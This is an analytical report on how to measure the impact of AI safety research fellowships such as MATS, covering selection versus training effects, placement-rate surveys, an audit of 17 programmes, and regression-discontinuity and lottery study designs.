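The best evidence is about who the mentor is. The German and Japanese studies both found that the choice of mentor had large effects that students' talent cannot easily explain, though both covered doctorates, which last years. There is less evidence about how much time mentors should spend. Ma and colleagues found that students did worse when their mentor had more students, which suggests that attention matters, but mentors with many students may differ in other ways. The median MATS fellow in 2023–24 reported communicating with their mentor for two hours each week, and 38% of fellows called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. Funders therefore have better grounds for asking who will supervise a project than for requiring a set number of meetings.

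The value of letting trainees choose their own question is harder to assess. Ma and colleagues found that the most successful students worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. This doesn't establish that beginners should choose their own projects. Scientists with long, successful careers write more papers, so the share they wrote with an early mentor shrinks automatically, and success may give people the freedom to change topic. The finding also covers whole careers, so it is compatible with Nanda's advice to borrow questions at first and choose them later, and with the most common arrangement at MATS in 2023–24, where mentors shaped the project without dictating it.

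None of these studies compared projects with fast and slow feedback. The case for fast feedback comes from practitioners and from the fact that people cannot correct mistakes they don't know about. That case is strong for learning to run experiments, where it favours project B because the newcomer can check every step. It favours project C for learning to judge which questions matter, because of the safety team's verdict.

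None of these studies varied project length either. Twelve weeks is plenty of time to practise running experiments, but a newcomer who spends all of it on one question finds out at most once whether a question was a good choice, and the programme may end before then. If the aim is to teach judgment, a mentor would probably do better to let the newcomer pick, test and abandon several small questions in the first few weeks than to assign one project for the whole summer.

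## Selection and training effects in AI safety fellowships

Fellowships usually cite their placement rate, the share of former fellows who now work in the field, as evidence that they are effective. MATS reports a rate of about 80%. But MATS also rejects about 94% of applicants, and those it accepts might well have entered the field without it.

Fellows' later success combines a training effect, which the programme caused, and a selection effect, which comes from who got in. Suppose that two years after a fellowship, 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, compared with 40% of rejected applicants, and that 65% of the alumni would have been working in the field by then without the fellowship. Of the 40-point gap, 15 points are training (80 − 65) and 25 are selection (65 − 40).

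In symbols, let *Y*₁ be a person's outcome with the fellowship and *Y*₀ the same person's outcome without it. Then, taking averages:

*Y*₁(fellows) − *Y*₀(rejected) = [*Y*₁(fellows) − *Y*₀(fellows)] + [*Y*₀(fellows) − *Y*₀(rejected)]

The equation holds for any numbers, because it only subtracts the 65 and adds it back. A programme can count the 80 and, with some effort, the 40. Nobody can observe the 65, which describes what the alumni would have done if the fellowship had turned them away. If the true figure were 80, the fellowship would have changed nothing. If it were 85, the fellowship would have left the field with fewer people. A fellowship can set back individuals, at least. When MATS asked alumni about negative effects, one replied that the programme had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement.

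The split between selection and training effects greatly changes a programme's cost per result. MATS spends $43,200 per fellow on stipend and compute. At a placement rate of 80%, that is $54,000 for each alumnus in the field. If training raises the placement rate by 15 percentage points, it is $288,000 for each person added to the field.

The term "training effect" is slightly misleading because it covers everything the programme caused. If a fellow learned nothing and got a job through a mentor's reference, the job still counts towards the effect.

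### Placement rates

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control (methods for limiting the harm a misaligned system could do), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person, or 1.4%, reported working on AI capabilities, and two more gave that answer too late for MATS to count.

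The first two groups add up to 78%. But about 85 alumni did not reply, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys.

The same report gives a second 78% figure, for the share of respondents who thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure concerns papers and blog posts, while the first concerns careers. It is unclear how many respondents the second percentage is based on. 78% of all 72 respondents would be 56 people, but only about 49 had published any alignment research, so MATS presumably calculated it from a smaller group.

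Fellows who stay in the field can be in quite different positions. MATS found that 61% of the fellows who took its extension in spring 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research and 22% were taking a PhD. Another 17% had not found employment by December. Placement figures may count permanent employees together with independent researchers on short grants, who may be looking for work again in six months.

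The more recent figure of 80% comes from MATS's recruitment announcements. In one, MATS specifies that the figure covers alumni who graduated before 2025. Leaving out very recent graduates is reasonable, but the shorter version uses only the word "alumni", so its readers would not know about the exclusion.

MATS received 123 replies to its 2025 survey but did not report how many people it had asked, and it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The employment figures are hard to use even as an upper bound. A breakdown by cohort, covering 106 of the respondents, implies that about 95% worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs (the companies that build the most advanced models), so at least three-quarters would have to be in both groups. In its summary of the same survey, MATS gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+".

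Looking fellows up avoids the problem of unanswered surveys. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, which works on AI governance. Clay found that about 80% were still in AI safety, but he produced this figure quickly, partly with AI tools, and didn't formally define what counted as working in the field. About 4.5% were at frontier labs but not explicitly on a safety team.

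Clay estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni, because they include only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have left the field may well drop it from their profiles. If Clay found half of the alumni, those known to work in AI safety make up only 40% of all alumni.

In Clay's data, 21.5% of the alumni had done at least one other fellowship, so more than one programme can count the same person among its alumni. Among alumni of ERA, a programme in Cambridge, 20% went on to another fellowship, and 15% of MATS alumni had done one before MATS.

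### Two attempts to separate the effects

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to estimate how many researchers it had added to the field. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced the careers of 101 people from three camps. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that grew out of it. Eight of the 21 also had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field. The camp had plausibly changed the careers of these eight, who made up 7.9% of the 101.

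The assessors also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 of the 249 replied. Four said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. The camp was therefore pivotal for 16.7% of those who replied, but for only 1.6% of all participants if it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply. The assessors estimated the share at 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence, and the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

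Removing people with experience was a crude correction. A machine learning researcher with five papers might never have thought about alignment without the camp, and a beginner might have entered the field anyway. The assessors were also close to the camp. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* discloses that Arb's directors were alumni and that the organisers could comment before publication. However, Sam Holton, who led the work, had expected that virtually all participants would have entered the field without the camp, and was surprised to find clear exceptions.

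BlueDot Impact used participants' applications to help estimate its course's effect on their careers. It runs an introductory course rather than a fellowship, but any programme with an application form could use the same method. According to its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, 18 of the 342 people it admitted in 2022 were already working on AI safety. By early 2024 the number was 123, or 36%. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and the other 20 had not expressed that interest. BlueDot concluded that most of the 20 would not have been in AI safety without the course, and that it had helped the other 85 enter the field sooner.

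On that reading, the course accounts for at most 6 points of the 36% placement rate. At about £440 per student, each additional person cost around £7,500. Both numbers could be too high or too low. Some of the 85 might never have acted on their plans without the course, and some of the 20 might have become interested anyway after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and AI was in the news.

In both programmes, most of the people a simple count would credit to the programme were already heading for the field or had relevant experience. The same is probably true of MATS, perhaps more so. Holton regards MATS as a "next step" for many people who have done AI Safety Camp, so its fellows tend to arrive further along.

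MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* used information from fellows' applications to predict who would publish after the programme. Given one fellow who later published and one who did not, its models ranked the one who published higher 72 to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. Guessing would give 50%. A fellow's publication record at the time of applying was a consistent predictor. The analysis tested the models on the same fellows it had used to build them, which overstates their accuracy, but the results still suggest that some of the papers MATS counts as output reflect habits the fellows brought with them.

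Applications were worse at predicting how mentors would rate fellows during the programme. They accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort, and coding test scores had almost no relationship with the ratings. Only admitted fellows were rated, after MATS had rejected most applicants, so these results don't show that MATS picks people almost at random or that its selection effect is small. A trait that barely predicts ratings among fellows could still help explain why fellows perform better than other people.

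### The audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited what 17 programmes had published about their results. Thomas-Walters had no stake in the programmes, which included MATS, SPAR, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, Anthropic's fellowship, LASR Labs, ERA and the Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy work. Thomas-Walters used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the programme's own page.

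| What programmes had published | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

None of the 17 programmes had admitted applicants at random, and those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on participants' own answers. But all 17 score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they could find out what happened to those they rejected, as Thomas-Walters urges. None had published anything on displacement. Studying it would require asking employers who else they could have hired.

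Some of the most impressive figures had the least supporting evidence. LASR Labs stated only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos gave its rate of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot, which had raised $35 million, advertised that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but did not define an impactful role or explain its count. Its analysis of the 2022 course was much more careful. Several organisations gave different figures in different places, which Thomas-Walters attributed to outdated pages rather than dishonesty.

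Thomas-Walters estimated that at least $70 million had gone into these programmes, and thought the best-funded ones shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. But this pattern is based on a handful of cases, and MATS does not fit it. MATS says it has the most money of any of the programmes, yet Thomas-Walters called it one of the most transparent in the audit.

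Another explanation, from MATS director Ryan Kidd, is that AI Safety Camp had a reason to pay for an assessment because it had trouble raising money, while the better-funded programmes had no such reason. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. If so, the zeros in the table reflect only public information, and the largest funder may know more. But other funders, applicants and rival programmes can't check its reasoning or learn from it.

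The audit soon prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programmes, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate, an attempt to allow for alumni who had not replied, and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good had chosen its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before running the courses. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to have one for its next cohort.

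Clay called the effect of fellowships on who enters the field "The Golden Egg" and asked for help measuring it. Thomas-Walters dated this request to January 2024 and criticized the apparent lack of any answer since. That date is probably two years too early. Clay found LinkedIn profiles for 218 MATS fellows and thought LinkedIn covered no more than half of alumni, but MATS had admitted only about 220 people by January 2024. A reader of Clay's post compared the 218 with the 446 fellows that MATS was reporting around the start of 2026. If Clay wrote the post then, the lack of an answer is much less surprising.

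### Speeding people up

Thomas-Walters noted that 30% of the alumni in MATS's 2024 survey would have taken part without a stipend, and argued that people this motivated would probably have entered alignment research anyway. That is plausible, though some may have been willing to work unpaid because they saw no other way into the field.

Kidd did not really dispute the point, but replied that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some would have entered the field anyway. MATS deliberately chooses the strongest applicants. Kidd argued that anyone with a better option, such as an immediate job offer, would presumably take it. But this shows only that MATS was the best option its fellows had, and their second-best option might have got them into the field nearly as quickly.

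Helping people enter the field sooner is a legitimate aim, but placement rates measure this badly because they only record who has joined by a given date. Saving a fellow a year adds nothing to the measured training effect if they would have joined before that date anyway, while a fellow who would otherwise have joined a month after it counts as a whole extra person.

The invented fellowship has 100 alumni and a training effect of 15 percentage points after two years, or 15 extra people in the field. If those 15 would otherwise never have joined, and each works for eight years, the programme has added 120 researcher-years. If 10 of them would have joined a year later anyway, it has added eight years for each of the other five but only one year for each of those 10, for a total of 50 researcher-years.

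Suppose the fellowship also brought each of the other 65 people into the field six months earlier. That adds 32.5 researcher-years, none of which would show up in the placement rate, and brings the total to 82.5. Slightly more than half of that total comes from speeding people up. So Kidd could be right that acceleration is most of what MATS does, and a study that measured only who was in the field after two years could miss much of the benefit.

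Six months is only a guess, however, and there is little evidence to replace it. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. But someone can publish sooner without starting a career sooner. It would be better to compare when fellows and similar applicants who did not get in started their first full-time jobs in AI safety. Those dates are often public.

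Fellows who complete the longest extension also spend up to fifteen months at MATS. If they could have started an equally useful job after six months, the programme has delayed that job, although their research in the meantime partly makes up for the delay.

### What alumni can know

Almost all the published evidence about what fellows would otherwise have done comes from the fellows themselves. They know things outsiders don't, such as which offers they turned down, whether they had already decided to change careers, and who introduced them to their co-founder. Someone who gave up a signed contract with a bank after a fellowship has good reason to credit the fellowship. But most people can't know whether they would have received another offer the following spring. Gratitude may also bias their answers, and they may remember their earlier plans as vaguer than they were. BlueDot's use of old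 application forms at least guards against faulty memory.

The wording of the question can change the result several-fold. MATS's 78% figure for publications combines the answers "possibly" and "probably". If everyone who gave those answers meant a 20% chance that the publication would not have happened without the programme, the programme was responsible for about 16% of the publications, but if they all meant 75%, it was responsible for about 59%.

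In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 60% of respondents credited something the funder had supported. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* explains that the respondents already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Most people who attended the same programmes and then went into something else therefore had no chance to answer. The survey can identify the programmes that successful people remember, but not how many attendees those programmes influenced. A respondent could also truthfully name a university group as a major influence even if they would have ended up in the same job without it.

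Founders give the most striking testimony. The best-known organisation linked to MATS is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A MATS recruitment announcement quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Hobbhahn told Bergal, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker, much the same, explaining that MATS had provided time to develop a research agenda and run experiments, and a place to find some of Apollo's first staff.

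This is much better evidence than a ticked survey box, because it describes specific benefits Hobbhahn got from the programme. But Hobbhahn also told Bergal about an earlier personal grant that removed any excuse not to work on AI safety, people in the Bay Area who urged the founding of Apollo, and the philanthropists who supplied its starting capital. Respondents to AI Safety Camp's survey also listed Apollo among the projects they went on to do with people from the camp. Perhaps Apollo needed all of these, in which case crediting each of them with Apollo and adding up the results would count it several times, as in Shah's example of Alice.

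The founders of Timaeus, an interpretability organisation that also came out of MATS, told MATS that something like their research agenda would probably have existed anyway, "but we probably accelerated it by more than a year". The "we" seems to mean the founders, so this describes how much they sped up the research and leaves open how much MATS sped them up. The founders of Cadenza Labs, another alignment organisation, were more definite about MATS's role, saying that their organisation would probably not have existed in any form without it.

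These cases matter even though MATS chose them as examples. If Apollo would not exist without MATS, that could be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements, and a programme with a small average training effect could still justify its cost. But nobody collects statements from people who might have founded something if they had not spent the year on a fellowship. Hobbhahn also attended in early 2023, when the field had far fewer programmes. Someone equally determined in 2026 could try several others if MATS rejected them, so any one programme is less likely to be indispensable.

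Even Hobbhahn's account supports funding fellowships, not choosing project B (the small network) over project C (the monitoring question). In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. A newcomer would have the same peers, stipend and office on either project, and could have the same mentor. To show that B trains people better, MATS would have to compare fellows who did different kinds of projects, and none of its published surveys does that.

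## What comparisons with rejected applicants can show

In a near-miss comparison, researchers compare applicants just above a fellowship's admission cut-off with those just below it. What the rejected applicants do next is a reasonable guide to what the fellows would have done without the fellowship.

### How the comparison works

Suppose a fellowship scores its applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Two years later, it looks up where the admitted and rejected applicants are working.

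| Score | Admitted | Working in AI safety after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 65 | No | 40% |
| 65 to 70 | No | 45% |
| 70 to 75 | Yes | 65% |
| 75 to 80 | Yes | 70% |

The simplest near-miss comparison is between the two middle rows, which differ by 20 percentage points. That gap overstates the effect of attending, because applicants with higher scores do better whether or not they attend. On either side of the cutoff, an application score five points higher goes with a result five percentage points higher in the last column. Applicants in the third row scored about five points higher than those in the second, so selection accounts for about 5 of the 20 percentage points.

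A regression discontinuity design removes that part. The analyst fits one line to the results of rejected applicants and extends it up to the cut-off, then fits another to the results of admitted applicants and extends it down. The 65 to 70 band has its midpoint at 67.5, so extending the first line to 70 gives 47.5%. Extending the second line down from 72.5 gives 62.5%. The jump at the cut-off is therefore 15 points. If *Y* is the outcome and *s* the score, the estimate is

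effect at the cut-off = (average *Y* as *s* falls to 70) − (average *Y* as *s* rises to 70)

In practice, some admitted applicants decline and some rejected ones get in from the waiting list, so economists call this version of the comparison "fuzzy". If 90% of people just above the line attend and 10% of people just below it do, crossing the line raises the chance of attending by 80 points. Dividing a 15-point difference in outcomes between the two groups by 0.8 gives an effect of about 19 points for the people whose attendance depended on which side of the line they fell on.

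The method assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff of 70 and that nobody can raise a favoured applicant's score to reach it. If an assessor can turn a 69 into a 71 for an applicant they like, the people just above the cutoff are no longer comparable with those just below. An unusual number of 70s and 71s, with few 68s and 69s, would be a warning sign.

Even a perfect discontinuity study only measures the effect on applicants near the cutoff. A lottery can measure the average effect on everyone in the draw, including the best applicants. If 200 applicants are good enough for 100 places and the fellowship draws names, the accepted and rejected groups differ only by chance, so the analyst can compare their averages without fitting any lines. The American Economic Association chose participants for its mentoring workshops this way.

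### What winners gain

Researchers in other fields have made these comparisons with thousands of applicants. Winning usually helps a career, but it is much less clear whether it makes anyone better at research, because winners get money, prestige and sometimes training together.

The closest match to a fellowship is a postdoctoral training grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used every application from 1980 to 2000 and found that a grant led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. A discontinuity design and an ordinary regression on all applicants gave about the same answer, which suggests that selection did not produce the result.

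That 20% already excludes what the researchers would have done anyway. The NIH result may not carry over to fellowships, even though it is well above the 3% net improvement (30% of a 10% gain) assumed earlier for one junior project, because a postdoctoral grant pays for far more than twelve weeks of research. An extra paper could come from having more time, a better laboratory or a grant that impresses collaborators, and the study cannot separate these from skill.

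An older NIH programme provides better evidence that people learned something. During the Vietnam War, young doctors, nicknamed the "Yellow Berets", could meet their military obligations by doing research at the NIH. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2021) followed 3,075 applicants from 1965 to 1975 and compared those who attended with those who passed a first screen but did not get in. Participants were about twice as likely to take a research-focused job afterwards. They also kept a distinctive style of research that connected laboratory work with patients, which prestige alone is unlikely to explain. However, the study adjusted for recorded differences between the groups rather than using a discontinuity design, so the NIH may have picked people who were more promising in ways the records missed.

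A grant's prestige and money can also help a career without teaching the recipient anything. Thijs Bol and colleagues studied just over 4,000 proposals to the Dutch research council between 2002 and 2008 for a grant aimed at people who had recently finished a doctorate. The council ranked proposals by score and funded those above a threshold, according to *Inequality in science funding* (2018), a summary of the study. Applicants just above the threshold later received more than twice as much research money as those just below it, and were 47% more likely to become full professors. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the funding gap grew because winners had more resources for writing further applications and losers stopped competing. Both could happen without the winners becoming better scientists.

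Early-career medical grants in Britain had a similar effect. According to *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, winners later brought in more research income, but their overall academic output was no different from that of unsuccessful applicants. Women who won did gain in citations and influence compared with women who did not. Grants for young medical scientists in Russia seem to have achieved even less. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no extra growth in papers or citations among winners. A small benefit appeared when studies from four other countries were added, but the author attributed it to winners who were already publishing often and would have kept improving without a grant. People running a fellowship that admits researchers who are already improving quickly could easily mistake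 that progress for the fellowship's effect.

A study of a start-up programme in Chile came closer to separating the effect of money from the effects of other support. Start-Up Chile gave each company it admitted about $40,000 and shared office space for six months. About a fifth of these companies also won places in an "entrepreneurship school" through a pitching competition. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) used data on 3,258 applicants to compare companies on either side of the cut-offs for the programme and the school. It found no evidence that cash and office space alone had any effect. Companies that also attended the school were 21% more likely to raise further money, and grew to an average of 1.8 employees instead of 0.9.

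The school's benefits may not have come from teaching. It consisted largely of half-hour monthly meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, along with publicity and introductions to prominent visitors. Being chosen was also a credential that investors could see. The results for the school come from only 276 competitors, of whom 59 got in, and Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board. Still, the study suggests that a fellowship might achieve little if it gives people only a stipend and a desk.

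### When rejection changes people

A near-miss comparison assumes that rejected applicants show what would have happened without the programme, but rejection can change people too. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won the NIH's main research grant, worth an average of $1.3 million over five years, with 623 who narrowly missed it. They first checked that the two groups had similar records before applying.

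Narrowly missing one grant raised an applicant's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by about 13 percentage points over ten years. Those who stayed published as many papers as the winners, and in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

The near-miss applicants might have done better because only the strongest of them stayed. To test this, the researchers removed winners with many papers but few highly cited ones until the two groups had the same dropout rate, and the near-miss group still did better. Moving to new topics, institutions or collaborators did not explain the result either. The researchers suggest that failure may have taught people something or made them work harder.

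To combine the two effects roughly, suppose 90 of 100 winners stay, compared with 79 of 100 people who narrowly missed, and everyone who stays publishes ten papers. The winners would then produce about 120 highly cited papers and the near-misses about 127. The higher share of highly cited papers among the near-misses roughly makes up for the larger number who left, not counting anything those who left wrote elsewhere.

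If rejection drives people out of AI safety, a study that compares fellows with applicants who narrowly missed admission will count the harm to the rejected as a benefit to the admitted. LawrenceC, an alignment researcher, writes in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* about knowing a few people who gave up on the field after MATS or a similar programme rejected them.

Even a small discouraging effect of rejection could matter a lot, because fellowships reject far more people than they admit. At MATS in summer 2026, 804 applicants reached the final stage and 126 received offers. If an offer raised each person's chance of working in the field by 10 points, MATS would add about 13 people. If rejection lowered the chance by 2 points for each of the other 678, the field would lose about 14. A near-miss comparison would show a 12-point effect and make the programme look successful.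 No fellowship has measured the effect of its rejections, which could also spur some people on, as in the NIH study. Anyone running a near-miss comparison should therefore ask rejected applicants whether the decision made them less likely to continue.

### How noisy selection is

In the audit of 17 programmes, Thomas-Walters argued that application scores near the threshold are close to random. If so, a study can include applicants some distance from the threshold without selection distorting the result much.

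The main evidence is that applications predicted mentors' ratings poorly at MATS. A MATS working document (2026), which combines 31 analyses of five cohorts, concludes that application features explain "at most ~25%" of the variation in ratings. However, 25% is closer to the average of its cohort figures than to the maximum. The document has no named author, is marked "Generated 2026-05-10" and refers to a note saved to "project memory", so somebody with access to the data probably produced it with an AI assistant.

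Some of the remaining variation comes from the ratings themselves. Mentors scored fellows on four scales, but a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the differences in scores. If a mentor likes one fellow more than another for reasons unrelated to their work, that preference could not have been predicted from their applications.

LawrenceC's post includes a smaller piece of evidence from an anonymous senior researcher. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already wanted to work on AI safety. They guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, then rated how promising each seemed now. The average rating rose by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large when most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and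 "below average".

The researcher didn't take the exercise too seriously, because the first set of ratings were guesses, made years later, at what the first impressions had been. Knowing how people's careers turned out probably made these guesses more accurate than the real first impressions. But those impressions came from conversations, and a programme that sees work samples and references ought to do better.

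Noise in the scores helps a near-miss study but isn't essential. A discontinuity design also works when scores predict success well, as long as people's prospects improve smoothly with their score across the cut-off. The cut-off doesn't have to be arbitrary either. A commenter from ML4Good objected that some programmes admit everyone who meets a fixed standard and vary the size of the cohort, but a fixed standard is still a cut-off, and the commenter expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates.

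### Where to draw the line at MATS

Comparing applicants on either side of a score cut-off is useful only if the cut-off determines who attends. On the empirical track at MATS, roughly the top 600 applicants by score went on to apply to mentors in summer 2026, but mentors almost never ranked anyone near the bottom of that group. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off therefore had almost the same chance of a fellowship, about zero, so comparing them would show nothing about how MATS affects its fellows.

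Mentors make the decision that matters later, when they rank their own applicants. They share no common score, and they look for different skills. Interpretability mentors, for example, give mathematics a lot of weight, while control mentors care more about software engineering. The best comparison group is probably the 63 people whom mentors ranked but who went onto the waiting list. An evaluator could match each of them with the lowest-ranked applicant who got an offer from the same mentor.

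Sixty-three pairs are too few to reliably detect the effect in the invented example, where 62.5% of one group and 47.5% of the other ended up in the field. The margin of error on the difference would be about 17 percentage points, larger than the 15-point effect. A study with a good chance of detecting that effect would need about 170 people in each group, or nearly three cohorts. A discontinuity design would need more, since it also has to estimate how outcomes change with scores.

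Rejected applicants may later join MATS or another fellowship, which changes what a comparison with them measures. MATS found that repeat applicants do better than first-time applicants, mostly because they get through the early stages more often. If someone narrowly misses one cohort and joins the next, comparing them with a fellow from the first measures the effect of a few months' delay. If they join another fellowship instead, the comparison measures how much better MATS is than that alternative. That would help a funder decide whether to expand MATS, but the difference could be zero even if fellowships as a group were extremely valuable.

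### The argument over trying it

Thomas-Walters proposed a study that would need no new cohort. Programmes would take the scores they already hold, check whether applicants just above and below the admission cutoff were working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later, and pool the results. Past applicants would have to consent, or the programmes would need another documented legal basis for using their data.

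A commenter at the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that researchers might look for an effect of 0.05 standard deviations with a sample too small to detect anything below 0.3, find nothing, and conclude that fellowships don't work. Another correctly replied that failing to find an effect is different from showing that there is none, which takes a separate test. Funders may miss this distinction when they read the result. Pooling data from several programmes would increase the sample size, but researchers would learn less about any one programme.

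The deeper objection was that a near-miss study looks at the wrong people. The ML4Good commenter guessed that the top three participants in a course of fifteen often have more impact than the other twelve combined, and said the course exists mostly for them. Those three are well above the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the programme may make the most difference to applicants near the cut-off.

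That reply is good if a fellowship's benefit is getting people into the field, but weaker if the fellowship makes strong researchers better or introduces co-founders. Thomas-Walters accepted that a threshold study might not settle whether a programme should exist, but thought it would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60. The two sides also disagree about how well anyone can identify the top three. The ML4Good commenter did not think that anyone admitted with a rating in the bottom tenth had ever ended up in the top tenth. But Beth Barnes, who went on to run the Alignment Research Center's evaluations project, told LawrenceC that she had probably fallen short of the usual standard on the admission test for a machine learning bootcamp.

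A lottery would include the strongest applicants, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. If one person in a cohort of 60 accounts for half its impact, the result depends heavily on whether the lottery admits that person. Any study design would need many cohorts to measure such rare successes.

One commenter suggested that MATS randomise a single round anyway, and Kidd, its director, gave several reasons not to. Mentors volunteer their time, choose their own fellows and would not accept fellows chosen at random. Kidd thinks every cohort matters because AI may match human abilities within a few years, and that giving a top mentor a slightly worse fellow could be a serious loss. Kidd described the prevailing attitude as a "wartime mentality". The most important results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

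These costs are real for a lottery, but Thomas-Walters, who proposed the retrospective study, pointed out that they hardly apply to it. Looking up former applicants takes no fellow away from a mentor. It also requires no wait, because people who applied in 2023 and 2024 have already had more than eighteen months to find jobs. Urgency is a reason to do the study soon, since it could show that money now going to one programme would do more good in another.

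MATS could run a lottery without overriding its mentors. A mentor who thought two applicants equally suitable could name both and have one picked at random. Mentors ranked 189 people for 126 offers in summer 2026, so there could have been at most 63 such pairs, and three cohorts with 63 pairs each would be about enough to detect the 15-point effect. Mentors with a clear favourite could still choose that person, but the study would provide no evidence about those applicants.

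The other objection to a lottery was that it would be unfair, since somebody who would have come first might lose a place, and perhaps a career, to bad luck. Supporters answered that the order of good applicants is mostly noise, and that people can accept a draw if they know the rules before applying. One supporter proposed giving the losers a certificate stating that they had qualified but not won the draw. This would be kinder and make the study more informative. If both groups had evidence of being good enough for MATS, any remaining difference between them would be due less to the prestige of selection and more to what happened during the fellowship.

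Whatever the study's design, outsiders need a reason to trust it, because a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results were flattering. One commenter therefore recommended that programmes publicly register their methods and the outcomes they will measure before starting the analysis, and that the person who classifies applicants' later jobs should not know who was admitted.

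To find out whether project B, the small network, is better training than project C, the monitoring question, mentors would have to randomly assign the projects to fellows willing to do either. Everyone would then take the same test of research judgment, graded by markers who didn't know which project each fellow had done. Nobody would lose a place, so the fairness objection would mostly disappear. But the difference between two projects is probably much smaller than the difference between a fellowship and no fellowship, and detecting it would take far more fellows than MATS admits in a year.

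## Whether skills from low-stakes projects transfer

A newcomer who spends a summer on project B will get better at studying networks that add hours on a clock. The field doesn't need many more studies of that kind, so the improvement has little value unless it carries over to other work, such as project C's question about monitors. Psychologists call this near transfer if the two tasks are alike and far transfer if they are not.

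Researchers have long disagreed about whether far transfer happens, partly because they mean different things by "far". Barnett and Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) splits the distance into nine dimensions. Three concern what transfers: how specific the skill is, whether it changes a person's speed, accuracy or approach, and whether they have to notice for themselves that it applies. The other six describe the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the people involved, and the form of the task, such as written or spoken.

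By most of these measures, C is close to B. Both are machine learning projects that produce code and a written report, and a newcomer could do one a few months after the other. Their purposes differ more, because B is an exercise and a safety team will act on the answer to C. The biggest difference may be what the newcomer has to notice without help. A mentor on B can suggest switching off part of the network to test a guess, but a newcomer on C may have nobody to point out that the monitor's apparent success has a more mundane explanation.

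### What experiments have found

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share identical elements, according to a National Academies chapter on training. Thorndike's experiments found little transfer even between similar tasks. People who practised estimating the areas of rectangles, for example, improved little on rectangles of a different size and shape.

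Recent studies have mostly tested whether demanding activities improve thinking in general. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses covering nearly 22,000 people who had done memory drills, chess, music, video games or exercise games. The effects below are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.30 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

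| Training and test | All studies, uncorrected | Stricter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drills, tested on other memory tasks (near) | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| All programmes, tested on reasoning and other distant skills (far) | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Chess alone, tested on distant skills (far) | 0.13 | 0.01 |

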